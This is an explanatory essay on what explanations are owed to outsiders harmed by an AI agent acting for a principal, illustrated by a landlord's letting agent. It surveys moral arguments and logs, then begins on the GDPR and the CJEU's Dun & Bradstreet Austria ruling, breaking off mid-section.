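# Explanations owed to outsiders harmed by an AI acting for someone else

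## Who acts, who is harmed, and what counts as an explanation

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone as well as answering their questions. It may send e-mails, fill in forms, hire tradesmen or change records, often with nobody watching each step. Some of these actions affect people who never chose the system and have no contract with anyone behind it. When one of them is harmed, they will naturally first ask for an account of what happened. It is unsettled who has to give that account, to whom and in what form. Data-protection law, administrative law and accident law each answer part of this question, as does technical work on working out what AI systems do.

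The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used products. To be included, a product had to be able to make consequential decisions with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through several steps, change its surroundings through tools, and handle vague instructions on new tasks. Much of the law on explanation predates such products and developed around simpler programs that score a person once and take no further action.

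### A landlord, an applicant and a neighbour

Suppose a landlord owns the flats at number 12 and leaves lettings and repairs to an AI agent. The landlord is the *principal*, the person the AI acts for. A software firm built the agent on another company's language model, and both companies are *developers*. The landlord is also the *deployer*, the one who puts the system to use. If the landlord had hired a letting agency to run the agent, the agency would be the deployer.

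The agent makes two mistakes in one week. The landlord requires tenants to earn £3,000 a month. An applicant earns £2,800 from her main job and £300 from weekend work, but the agent reads only the payslip from her main job and turns her down. Then it books a plumber to shut off the water at number 12 for a repair, but copies the house number from an old invoice that wrongly lists number 14. The plumber shuts off the water there, and the neighbour goes without it for two days.

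Neither of them is the principal, the deployer or a developer, so both are *outsiders*. ("Third party" is the everyday term, but data law uses it more narrowly.) The applicant is a *decision subject* because the AI made a decision about her. The neighbour is a *bystander*. The agent had no file on him and decided nothing about him, and his taps ran dry as a side effect of a task it was doing for someone else. The difference matters in practice because laws that grant explanations mostly apply to decisions about a person.

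Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded publicly reported incidents by who was harmed and found that most hurt people or groups who had not used the system. This is weaker evidence about agents than it looks, because the most common cause was malicious use, largely deepfakes. In those cases a person set out to do the damage, whereas the landlord did not mean to harm the neighbour.

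An economist would call the neighbour's loss an externality because it falls on someone outside the deal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to agents and adds that an agent that misreads a page keeps making bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops the agent, whereas a clerk makes only one. If the old invoice stays in the landlord's files, number 14 may lose its water at every repair.

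### Five forms of explanation

People who ask for an explanation can mean different things. Five forms of explanation cover most of what the applicant and the neighbour might want.

| Form | For the applicant | For the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice**: an AI acted, and for whom | An AI agent working for the owner of number 12 assessed your application. | An AI agent working for the owner of number 12 booked the plumber who shut off your water. |
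| **Record**: what it did | It opened your form and one payslip, compared your pay with the minimum, and sent a refusal at 14:10. | It searched old invoices, copied "14" from one of them, and sent the plumber a booking. |
| **Reasons**: the grounds for the act | Your pay of £2,800 is below the £3,000 minimum. | The pipes at number 12 needed repair, and the agent had the wrong address for them. |
| **Counterfactual**: what would have changed the outcome | With £200 more a month, or with your second payslip counted, you would have passed. | If anyone had checked the booking against the landlord's own address, your water would have stayed on. |
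| **Justification**: a defence of the act, or an admission of wrong | The minimum protects against unpaid rent, but leaving out your weekend job was a mistake. | The landlord had no right to cut off your water and accepts the blame. |

Notice may be worth the most to the neighbour, even though it seems the least of the five. He knows only that his taps are dry, so he will probably ring the water company. The applicant at least knows whose flat she applied for.

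Reasons are much more useful to the applicant than to the neighbour. The reasons she gets are about her, so she can check them, and she can see from the figure of £2,800 that a payslip is missing. The agent had a reason to book a repair at number 12, but it cut off the neighbour's water by mistake, so any "reason" he is given is really a cause.

Counterfactuals also serve the two people differently. The applicant can use hers as advice to find another £200 or send the second payslip again. The neighbour could not have done anything to keep his water on, so his counterfactual is about what other people should have done, which brings it close to evidence of fault. His is also harder to produce. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that counterfactuals appeal partly because nobody has to open the "black box" to generate them. For the applicant, someone enters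 a higher salary, runs the assessment again and sees whether the answer changes. For the neighbour, someone would have to reconstruct the whole errand, including the old invoices.

Justification differs in kind from the other four. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, adopts a distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) similarly distinguishes descriptive from normative explainability. "The agent copied the wrong house number" explains what happened but doesn't justify it. A landlord could provide everything in the first four rows of the table without saying whether the neighbour should have been treated better.

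### The system in general, or this one act

An explanation can describe how a system works in general or why it did one particular thing, and it can come before the act or after it. Both distinctions go back to a 2017 dispute about European data law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi illustrated them with credit scoring in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. Before any decision, the provider can tell a customer what kinds of data the system uses, what the score is for and what consequences it may have. Afterwards, the provider can also tell her which of her data counted and how much. They argue that an explanation given beforehand can only be general, since there is no decision yet to explain, though they allow that a simple and fully disclosed model would let people predict its decisions.

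Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that there is mostly no difference between explaining a system in general and explaining a particular decision. The systems of the day were deterministic, so the same input to the same model gave the same output. Anyone with a complete account of the system and the customer's data could therefore work out the decision about her, even before the lender issued it. They granted that a system with randomised output would be an exception, but thought it untypical and saw nothing further to explain about a random result.

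The reply is convincing for a program that scores one form, but it seems much weaker for agents. *From Features to Actions* (2026) sets out the contrast formally. A traditional system computes one output from one input, *y* = *f*(*x*). An agent produces a trajectory, (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …), by repeatedly taking an action *a* in a state *s* and receiving an observation *o* from the world. The invoice that led to the neighbour's harm was one of those observations. The agent came across it halfway through the errand, and the landlord's instructions didn't mention it. Language models also usually generate text with some randomness, so the same instructions might have led to a different search and no harm. The neighbour could not identify the wrong invoice from the landlord's request and a complete description of the agent, so he needs somebody to have kept a record of that run.

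The two outsiders also differ in when they can be given an explanation. The landlord can tell applicants on the form that an AI will compare their pay with a minimum. Nobody knew the errand would affect the neighbour, so he can learn almost nothing useful until after the harm.

### Where an explanation could come from

Such a record is made from the *log*, also called a transcript or trace, which stores an AI's inputs, outputs and actions. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, write that a log typically contains the agent's actions, each call to an outside tool and what it returned, timestamps and intermediate states. They observe that most methods for analysing these logs serve developers who are looking for bugs. Their own method turns a log into a plain-language account for the agent's users, who are closer to the neighbour's position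 than developers are, but it does not address outsiders like him.

A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes while reasoning, before it answers or acts. It is *faithful* if the stated reasons match what actually produced the behaviour, but it can read like a confession even when they don't. Vineis and colleagues repeat a warning that showing people this text may create only an illusion of explanation.

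*Interpretability* methods examine the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, instead of its words. They require access to the model itself, which most firms that sell agents do not have. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that only the companies behind those models and Chinese developers ran models of their own.

Different parties tend to hold different parts of a full explanation. The landlord knows what instructions the agent had, the software firm probably holds the log, and only the model's developer can look inside the model. Even a well-organized log can be false. Brandes devised mechanical checks for decision records and found that a false record passes all of them. The checks can confirm that a record has the right parts, but someone has to compare it with outside evidence to find out whether it is true.

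### An account needs someone to hear it

Suppose the landlord sends the neighbour a polite letter about the invoice. If the neighbour cannot ask a follow-up question, and nothing happens to the landlord if the letter is wrong, the letter is a courtesy. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives the standard account of this difference in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He says accountability exists where an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, an ombudsman or even a journalist. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only giving out information. He also does not count transparency as accountability, because a company can publish a great deal without anyone in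 particular examining it.

Bovens had public bodies in mind, and two parts of his scheme are harder to apply to an AI agent. One is the actor. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that an agent in the legal sense is a person who agrees to act under a principal's control and who can face fines or criminal penalties for misbehaving. Software does not consent, and it has nothing a penalty could take away. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) propose treating the AI as a "proxy actor" whose stated rationale serves as the account, but they say explicitly that this is an auditing device and does not imply that the AI is responsible. That seems right, because an agent's own account can be evidence, but a person or a company has to answer for it. Outsiders often cannot tell which one, a difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The neighbour's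 dry taps can be traced to whoever mistyped the invoice, the firm whose product searched it, the company whose model relied on it, a landlord who let the agent book without asking, and a plumber who did not check.

The other difficulty is the forum, since outsiders often have no practical one. The neighbour can complain to the landlord, but the landlord would then be judging their own conduct. He can also go to court, which meets all of Bovens's requirements for a forum, but court is slow and expensive for a dispute over two days without water, and it is no use until he knows whom to sue. Agency law has old rules about agents who do not disclose their principal. Whether he deserves a better forum is a moral question that the definition does not settle.

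Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for better routes in public documents about AI agents. They collected 63: 46 research papers and 17 other items, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Each had to describe a system that could act beyond a single exchange of text, in enough detail to code at least two of the functions that surround and control it. They deliberately chose documents rich in such detail, so the collection is not a representative sample. One coder marked each function as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable, and marked it present only if the document gave explicit evidence of it. For contestability, the document had to show a route by which a person could challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy. A feedback form with no documented review did not qualify.

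The documents described agents' actions much more clearly than any means of challenging or repairing their effects. Of the 63 documents, 40 were clear about the tools an agent used and 37 about logs or similar traces. Only 2 were clear about how to undo or repair the effects, and only 1 about contestability. That one was a general framework for designing contestable AI and did not include a running agent. Effects on outsiders were clearly visible in 30 documents, partly visible in 15 and unclear in 18. Shi and DiFranzo report that the documents showing such effects rarely described notice, standing (a recognised right to complain), an identifier that an outsider could use to refer to the action, or a route to challenge it.

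The direction of this result is more reliable than the numbers. No second coder checked the first coder's work. Notice and standing had no coding field of their own, so "rarely" is the researchers' reading of the documents, not a count. Many of the papers describe test environments, such as a simulated airline desk, with no real passengers to complain, so their omission of notice and standing is weak evidence about real airlines. Shi and DiFranzo claim only to show what is publicly visible, and a deployed system may have controls that nobody has written about.

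Staufer and colleagues' survey of actual products also found that, as of the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default for telling users or third parties that they were dealing with an AI. The makers of business products generally left that duty to their customers. Six of the 30 agents presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. A plumber who takes online bookings could not easily tell such an agent from a person, and if a neighbour asked who had sent him, the plumber could say little.

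## Moral arguments for and against owing outsiders an explanation

The missing complaint routes that Shi and DiFranzo noticed are a fault only if somebody owes outsiders an explanation. Philosophers have mostly debated this for people like the applicant, who face a decision by a bank, an employer or a public office. Few had bystanders in mind, and the best-known arguments for a right to explanation apply poorly or not at all to the neighbour. Older ideas about what wrongdoers owe their victims fit his case better, but they are harder to apply when a machine did the harm.

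### Having a justification and giving one

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that morality is a matter of what people can justify to one another. On his view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Testing a principle means comparing the burden it puts on one person with the burden each other person would bear without it, so a small convenience to many people cannot outweigh a serious harm to one.

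The neighbour does well on this test. He could reasonably reject a principle that let people have software order building work with no check on the address, since he bears the risk and a check would take the landlord a minute. The applicant could reject a principle that let landlords refuse people without reading what they had sent in. So the landlord has probably wronged both of them. But anyone could work this out in an armchair, without either of them hearing a word about it. As an argument for explanation, it would have to run like this:

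1. People must be able to justify their conduct to everyone it affects.
2. If you must be able to justify your conduct to someone, you must actually do so when they ask.
3. So the landlord must explain the agent's conduct to the applicant and the neighbour when they ask.

Scanlon defends something like the first premise, but the second doesn't follow from it. A driver who passes a pedestrian at a safe speed is acting on a principle the pedestrian could not reject, but does not have to stop and explain this to the pedestrian.

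Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher, comes closer to supplying the second premise. In *The Right to Justification* (English translation 2012), he argues that every person has a basic right to reasons for the norms that bind them, and that these must be reasons nobody could reject on grounds that hold equally for everyone. He also wants real institutions where people can demand and contest such reasons. But his argument is about the norms people live under. The applicant could use it to ask why landlords may set income minimums, and both outsiders could use it to claim a say in whether the law should let software book repairs unsupervised. It is less useful for the narrower question of why the neighbour's taps ran dry.

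A more promising way to fill the gap is to apply Scanlon's test to rules about explaining as well. The neighbour could surely reject a rule that let the landlord stay silent. Without an explanation, he cannot tell whether he will lose his water again or whom to ask for his costs, and the landlord would lose only the time it takes to write a letter. The pedestrian has no comparable complaint against drivers who drive on. The test seems to give the right answer in both cases, but it makes the duty depend on how much work the explanation takes. Two days without water would justify a letter giving notice and the main facts, but hardly a week's work by the engineers who built the model.

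### Standing up for oneself inside an institution

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses Scanlon's method in just this way. She treats a right as a limit on somebody's discretion. To count as a right, the limit has to protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a tolerable cost. Her argument is roughly this:

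1. People have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy* within hierarchical institutions that they cannot realistically avoid.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
3. People need explanations to protect it, and mere evidence of unfairness is not a good enough substitute.
4. Decision-makers can give those explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from decision-makers in such institutions.

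Informed self-advocacy is the ability to have a say in the rules, plan one's life around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Josef K., the defendant in Kafka's *The Trial* who never learns the charge against him, can do none of these things.

For the third premise she uses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal employment regulator. Most applicants don't have a parent with legal training, and someone who knows their score but not why the employer thinks it matters would struggle to see that they have anything to complain about.

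The fourth premise depends on keeping the explanations modest. Decision-makers owe people an outline of the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, and access to free expert help, like that of a caseworker in a welfare system. They do not have to explain how the machine handled an individual case. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian welfare programme that averaged each claimant's yearly income across fortnights and, as a result, sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had handled their own case.

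The applicant's case supports this. If the landlord tells her that the agent compares monthly income with £3,000, she can tell that something has gone wrong, because she earns £3,100. It is less clear that she has a right to an explanation at all. A single private landlord is barely an institution, and she can apply elsewhere. Vredenburgh excludes low-stakes decisions and ranks a single employer's rejection below a refusal of credit, and one refused flat looks more like the employer's rejection. If most landlords in the city used the same agent, the applicant could not escape its mistake by applying elsewhere, and her claim would be much stronger.

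The first premise doesn't apply to the neighbour. Like the applicant, he can't avoid the landlord's agent, but the landlord has no authority over him, and there was never a rule about number 14 for him to influence or obey. Of the three abilities, only holding people to account is relevant to him. He also needs to know how one particular errand went wrong. Vredenburgh calls this run transparency, a term she borrows, and her right does not generally require it. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, makes the related argument that opaque algorithms obstruct people in shaping their own lives, but he too is concerned with life-changing decisions, and a dry tap is neither life-changing nor a decision about the neighbour.

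Other philosophers doubt that the argument works even for decision subjects. Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, point out that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and someone can check it. They argue that when the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria instead of setting them in advance, these two requirements conflict with making accurate decisions, so a general duty to explain fully would make decisions worse. This objection would apply to an agent told to find "a good tenant" and left to work out what that means, but not to the landlord's minimum, which the landlord set beforehand. Cordasco and Véliz accept that legality, fairness or trust can still sometimes require a full explanation.

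Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, are more sceptical. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. The applicant's case is arguably one of these, since only she knows about the weekend job. How rare these cases are is an empirical question, and the answer may change as agents take over small decisions that nobody reviews.

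### Gaming and placation

People who know the rules can game them. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 1. Why (not)?* (2024) lists gaming among the real drawbacks of transparency, along with the exposure of trade secrets and the pressure to oversimplify complex procedures. It recommends weighing these drawbacks case by case, as with any conflict of rights. Vredenburgh replies more specifically that gaming does harm when people pursue a proxy for what matters, as when a university builds a sports hall to climb a ranking that is meant to track student welfare. If the explanation tells people what actually causes good results, acting on it does some good. An applicant who learns that she needs a higher income may earn more, but she may also forge a payslip, which Vredenburgh's reply doesn't address.

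The risk that people will game the system is hardly an objection to giving an explanation to a neighbour whose water was cut off by an AI agent's plumber, because people don't try to lose their own water supply. A detailed record could still help a malicious person, who might learn that a false invoice is enough to send the plumber to any address. That is a reason to give the record to the neighbour or a court without publishing it.

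The more serious worry is that explanations may placate people. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather have policymakers face the trade-offs of opaque systems openly. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that counterfactuals and transparency both promise to empower citizens but leave them dependent on others. For example, the applicant might receive a counterfactual saying that another £200 a month would have got her the flat. This is true and sounds helpful, but it could send her looking for extra shifts when the landlord should be reading her second payslip.

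Vredenburgh relies mainly on experts who are free to consult to protect people from misleading explanations. An expert who sees many refusals can spot a pattern that no single applicant could. For high-stakes decisions that distribute harms or entitlements, she would also rule out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply. Neither measure offers much help to a bystander whose accident is the only one of its kind. He needs to be able to check a reassuring but misleading letter against the record.

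### Whether a well-grounded decision needs explaining

Another objection is that an explanation is the wrong thing to ask for, because people want a good decision. *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) gives this idea a precise form by arguing that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they judge. Some of these duties are epistemic, concerning what the decision-maker knows and on what evidence, and others are practical, concerning how they act on that knowledge. Using an opaque system can breach these duties. If the wrong lies in such a breach, the landlord wronged the applicant when the agent passed over her second payslip. An explanation afterwards does not undo that, and she needs somebody to look at her application again.

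This seems right about the applicant, but an explanation would still be useful to her. She cannot tell from a bare refusal whether anyone considered her properly, so she needs at least the figure the agent used before she can ask for the second look. Duties to decision subjects don't cover the neighbour unless someone stretches them. Whoever orders work on a building plausibly has a duty to consider who else shares the pipe, but this is ordinary care for other people's safety and property, and it doesn't depend on anybody having judged the neighbour.

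A blunter version of the objection holds that opaque systems are acceptable if they are accurate enough. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) responds by citing experiments in which accurate AI did not produce good outcomes. In one, people used a system that was right 86% of the time to help them judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They scored 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% of people working alone, because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates, and those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

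These experiments show that accuracy is not enough when a person makes the final decision, but they do not show that explanations fix the problem. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation methods barely improve people's performance, though a few studies that tailored the explanation to the task had better results. The experiments also concern people using an AI, and an AI agent may have nobody in that role. His argument about correction is more relevant to outsiders. He argues that someone who wants to contest the reasoning behind a decision has to know what it was, and that a system nobody can contest will keep making the same mistakes. He offers no experimental support for this, but the old invoice in the landlord's files illustrates it.

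### Trust, and whether repair would be enough

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, begin from consent. When a customer ticks a box, she agrees to let a company do something with her data, on the strength of an explanation given in advance. With machine learning that explanation is bound to be incomplete, because the company itself cannot foresee what the system will infer or how it will use the data later. Their argument has two premises:

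1. Informed consent to algorithmic decision-making is incomplete without an assurance of trust.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is a unique help in giving that assurance.

They conclude that a right to later explanation helps to complete the consent in a way nothing else can. Asking for consent is somewhat like making a promise. The company invites the customer to rely on it for things neither of them can predict, and so becomes accountable to her. People whom the system has harmed or wronged therefore have a right to a *remedial explanation* of what happened and why. Everyone whose data the company uses also has a right to an *updating explanation* of what it has been doing with the data, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting it.

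The applicant fits this argument well, since she filled in the landlord's form and handed over her payslips. Her complaint is even stronger if the form did not mention an AI. The neighbour handed over nothing, and nobody asked him to trust anyone. Kim and Routledge say that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where a company doesn't need consent. The landlord did need the neighbour's permission to cut off his water but never sought it, and the argument depends on a request that invites trust. Kim and Routledge come closest to discussing bystanders when they ask whether the public may demand to know how a self-driving car makes its decisions. They think it may, so that people can form sensible views on policy, but they admit that this could stretch the analogy with informed consent.

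Kim and Routledge help the neighbour more when they answer the objection that victims are entitled only to repair. On this view, the landlord should pay for the neighbour's bottled water and a night in a hotel, but owes him no explanation. Kim and Routledge reply that victims need an explanation to find out who is responsible for putting things right and what needs correcting. They also argue that repairing a moral wrong takes an apology as well as money, and that a genuine apology includes an explanation. This should be the sort of explanation a wrongdoer gives a victim, not necessarily a scientific one, and it should not use the algorithm as a scapegoat.

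Neither reply depends on consent, so both apply to a bystander. How strong they are depends on the harm. If the landlord knocks on the door of number 14 the next morning, pays, and deletes the invoice, the first reply no longer gives a reason for further explanation. The landlord's apology still needs a sentence or two about the wrong address. So for small losses, the objection is mostly correct once the victim has been told. It is much weaker where money cannot restore what the victim lost, as when someone has died.

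### Answering to the person harmed

In *The Mark of Responsibility* (2003), the legal philosopher John Gardner argued that being responsible, in the most basic sense, is being able to account for oneself by offering justifications and excuses. He thought rational beings want to be able to do this because they want their lives to make sense. On this view, explaining oneself is part of being a responsible agent, and a landlord who pays compensation but refuses to explain himself has not fully met his responsibility. However, the ability to explain oneself does not determine who is entitled to an explanation.

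In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall argues that moral obligations are what people have the authority to demand of one another. He imagines someone standing on your foot. You could point out that pain is bad, as any onlooker could, or you could demand that they get off, as the person whose foot it is. The demand carries an authority that the observation lacks, and it presupposes that the other person can recognise that authority and act on it. Darwall also holds that the victim of a wrong has a special standing to complain, seek amends and forgive.

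Together, the two accounts give an argument that covers the neighbour whether or not he consented or belonged to any institution. A person who suffers a wrong has standing to demand that the wrongdoer answer for it, by offering a justification or an excuse or by admitting that there is none. The landlord can do this, and so owes the neighbour an answer when the neighbour asks. The applicant can make the same demand, because she was entitled to an honest comparison of her income with the stated minimum even though she had no claim to the flat.

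The first premise is the weak point, because the neighbour does not yet know that he has been wronged. Perhaps the landlord took every sensible precaution, or the water company sent the plumber. If only people who could already prove a wrong had standing to ask, hardly anyone could ask. It seems better to say that serious signs of a wrong are enough for standing, and that a truthful "we were not at fault, and here is why" is then a complete answer. Kim and Routledge similarly extend their updating explanation to data subjects who reasonably suspect that a company has harmed them.

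Civil recourse theory turns this moral standing into a legal power. Its main proponents, the American tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, set it out at length in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020). Torts are civil wrongs such as negligence, and in their view each is done to a particular person. They argue that because the state forbids that person to take revenge, it owes them a civilised alternative, which is the power to sue the wrongdoer for redress. The victim decides whether to use it. Goldberg and Zipursky deny that tort law is chiefly a way to spread the cost of accidents or discourage them.

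This is the first argument that gives the neighbour a stronger claim than the applicant. Carelessly cutting off someone's water is at least the kind of thing tort law deals with, whereas turning down a tenant usually is not, unless the refusal is discriminatory or breaks some other specific rule. But the theory offers redress, which generally means money, and a defendant can settle on the first day without explaining anything. This strengthens the objection that repair is enough, since even in a body of law meant to call wrongdoers to account, payment usually ends the case. Goldberg and Zipursky can reply that paying under a legal demand is itself a way of answering to the victim. It is, but the payment doesn't tell him what happened.

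### An AI has no reasons to report

All these arguments depend on there being an explanation to give, which Taylor (2023) doubts in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. She starts from the idea that one can at least partly explain an event by naming a factor that made a difference to it. Which factor is suitable depends on why the person is asking. A woman refused a mortgage may learn that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference, but that isn't enough if she wants to know whether the refusal was fair. Loan history might matter because it shows how she handles credit, or only because it correlates with wealth, so she has to ask for the reason behind the factor. By a reason, Taylor means an agent's own motivation. She thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is as misguided as blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car, and recommends judging such systems by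 their outcomes.

Language models complicate this because they will supply reasons for nearly anything on request. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public-law blog, discusses how generative AI could make it easy for officials to write the justifications required of them. This makes Taylor's point more pressing, since a reader can no longer infer from a well-written reason that somebody had it.

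Her objection weakens the applicant's case more than the neighbour's. The neighbour asked only for a cause, and the wrong house number is one. Her alternative, judging a system by its outcomes, also helps him very little. Outcomes can show that a system treats thousands of people unfairly, but he has only one errand at one address to point to, which is too little to show a pattern.

Taylor considers one way out, which is that an automated system might have reasons "by proxy", namely those of the company using it. She replies that companies usually keep those reasons hidden as well. That is true, but a company that hides its reasons still has them, and someone with standing can demand to hear them. The demand has to be for the right thing, though. The landlord had no reason for sending a plumber to number 14, and it would be a fiction to lend them one. They did have reasons, good or bad, for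 handing repairs to an agent. So the reply to Taylor works better as an argument about delegation:

1. Handing a task to an AI agent is itself a decision, and a person or organisation makes it.
2. People must answer for decisions that foreseeably expose others to harm.
3. So the principal must answer to those harmed for the decision to delegate, whether or not the agent had any reasons for what it did.

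It is enough that an agent booking plumbers will foreseeably send one to the wrong place now and then, even if nobody could have foreseen that this particular neighbour would be affected. The neighbour can then ask why the landlord gave this job to software, what it was allowed to do without approval, and who was supposed to notice a mistake. The landlord might say that the agent had made hundreds of bookings without an error, and that any job involving the mains went to a person for approval, but this check failed for some reason. Or they might say that the agent was cheap and they never thought about it. Both answer his questions, and the difference between them is what he cares about. Similarly, the applicant can ask why nobody reviewed refusals that were within a few hundred pounds of the threshold.

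Comparison with human helpers suggests that someone who uses software should have to answer these questions more fully. If the landlord had sent a caretaker, the neighbour could have asked the landlord why they trusted him, and then asked the caretaker why he acted as he did. An AI agent may offer no answer, or only generated text. Since the principal chose an arrangement with one fewer person who can answer, it seems fair to expect tighter limits and better records in return.

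The principal also has to defend its choice of system. Cardiff University's post argues that nobody should use an AI where the stakes are high if its decisions cannot be explained. But Buijsman would allow opaque AI in a supporting role, as long as a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output. A principal who picked an agent that keeps no log and then says "we cannot tell what it did" is conceding a problem with that choice. For some tasks, there may be no defensible choice of AI. AUSPUBLAW raises the possibility that officials cannot delegate their duty to think, in which case an official who hands that duty to an AI is at fault whatever the AI writes.

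### The answers that nobody can give

The delegation argument has a limit. "We tested it, we capped its spending, and a person reviewed a sample every week" may be an excellent defence, but the landlord could send the same sentence to everyone the agent ever harms. It explains the landlord's general policy without answering the neighbour's question about his water.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the worry that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does into four problems. The first is a gap in culpability, where harm occurs and nobody is fairly to blame. The second is a gap in moral accountability, where people cannot explain what happened because they do not understand the system they were using. The third is the same failure by public officials, who owe citizens an explanation, and the fourth is that too few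 people see preventing harm as their job. Questions about how a landlord delegated work to an AI agent help a lot with the fourth, since a landlord who expects to face them has a motive to set limits. They can also reveal that someone was to blame when nobody seemed to be. They help least with moral accountability, because the landlord may have chosen the agent carefully and still have no idea why it selected one invoice over another.

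Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is to design systems for "meaningful human control". The system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour should trace back to at least one person who understands both the technology and their own responsibility for it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) propose something similar for individual decisions. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that closing a responsibility gap often takes a human who is directly responsible for the decision and has the system's reasons available when making it. This would suit the applicant, whose refusal could wait a day for somebody to read it, but it is a poor fit for AI agents in general, because people mostly buy them to avoid approving each step.

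In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible consists of a flexible set of practices, which people can adapt to new kinds of actor. Asking for reasons is one such practice and blaming or sanctioning is another, so if one fails, the others can still work. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), he proposes machines that can recognise a demand for answers and respond to it. The neighbour could ask such a machine who sent the plumber and get a reply within seconds. But the machine loses nothing by apologising, and he has no reason to believe its reply unless it matches the log.

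Buijsman notes that philosophers still dispute whether responsibility is ever truly absent in such cases, and adds that opacity makes it hard to give an account afterwards either way. That practical difficulty probably matters more to the two outsiders than the dispute does. If nobody can say why the agent refused the applicant, the landlord can set the refusal aside, read both payslips and make a new decision, with reasons the landlord can explain and defend. But nobody can go back and decide again whether to shut off the neighbour's water. If no one kept a record of what the agent did that day, even a willing and honest landlord will have nothing to tell the neighbour.

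## A refused phone contract: the right to an explanation in European data law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, gives people in the applicant's position a right to an explanation. For years lawyers disagreed about what the right included, and some doubted that it existed. The clearest answer came from a dispute in Vienna over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

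### Ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in such assessments, had carried it out. The operator was therefore the principal, and CK was a decision subject who had not chosen the firm that scored her.

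The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment in CK's case, records that the firm sent her only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, but the refusal had apparently rested on a bad one, and she had no explanation for the difference.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm went to the Federal Administrative Court and argued that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more. In October 2019 the court found that the firm had broken the GDPR, at least because it had not properly explained why it could say no more. The court did not specify what the firm had to disclose. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused, saying the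 firm had already told her enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since the ruling.

CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to work out what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert said the firm had to disclose at least the personal data behind each factor (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the firm had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

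In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether the GDPR required so much. The CJEU paused the case for 14 months because of a similar German case, and ruled on 27 February 2025. The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court, so CK's case went back to Vienna more than five years after she had first won there.

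### When a score counts as a decision

Two articles of the GDPR work together here. Article 22 restricts automated decisions about people, and it applies when three conditions hold:

1. Somebody or something makes a decision.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which may include profiling (using a person's data to evaluate or predict things about them).
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

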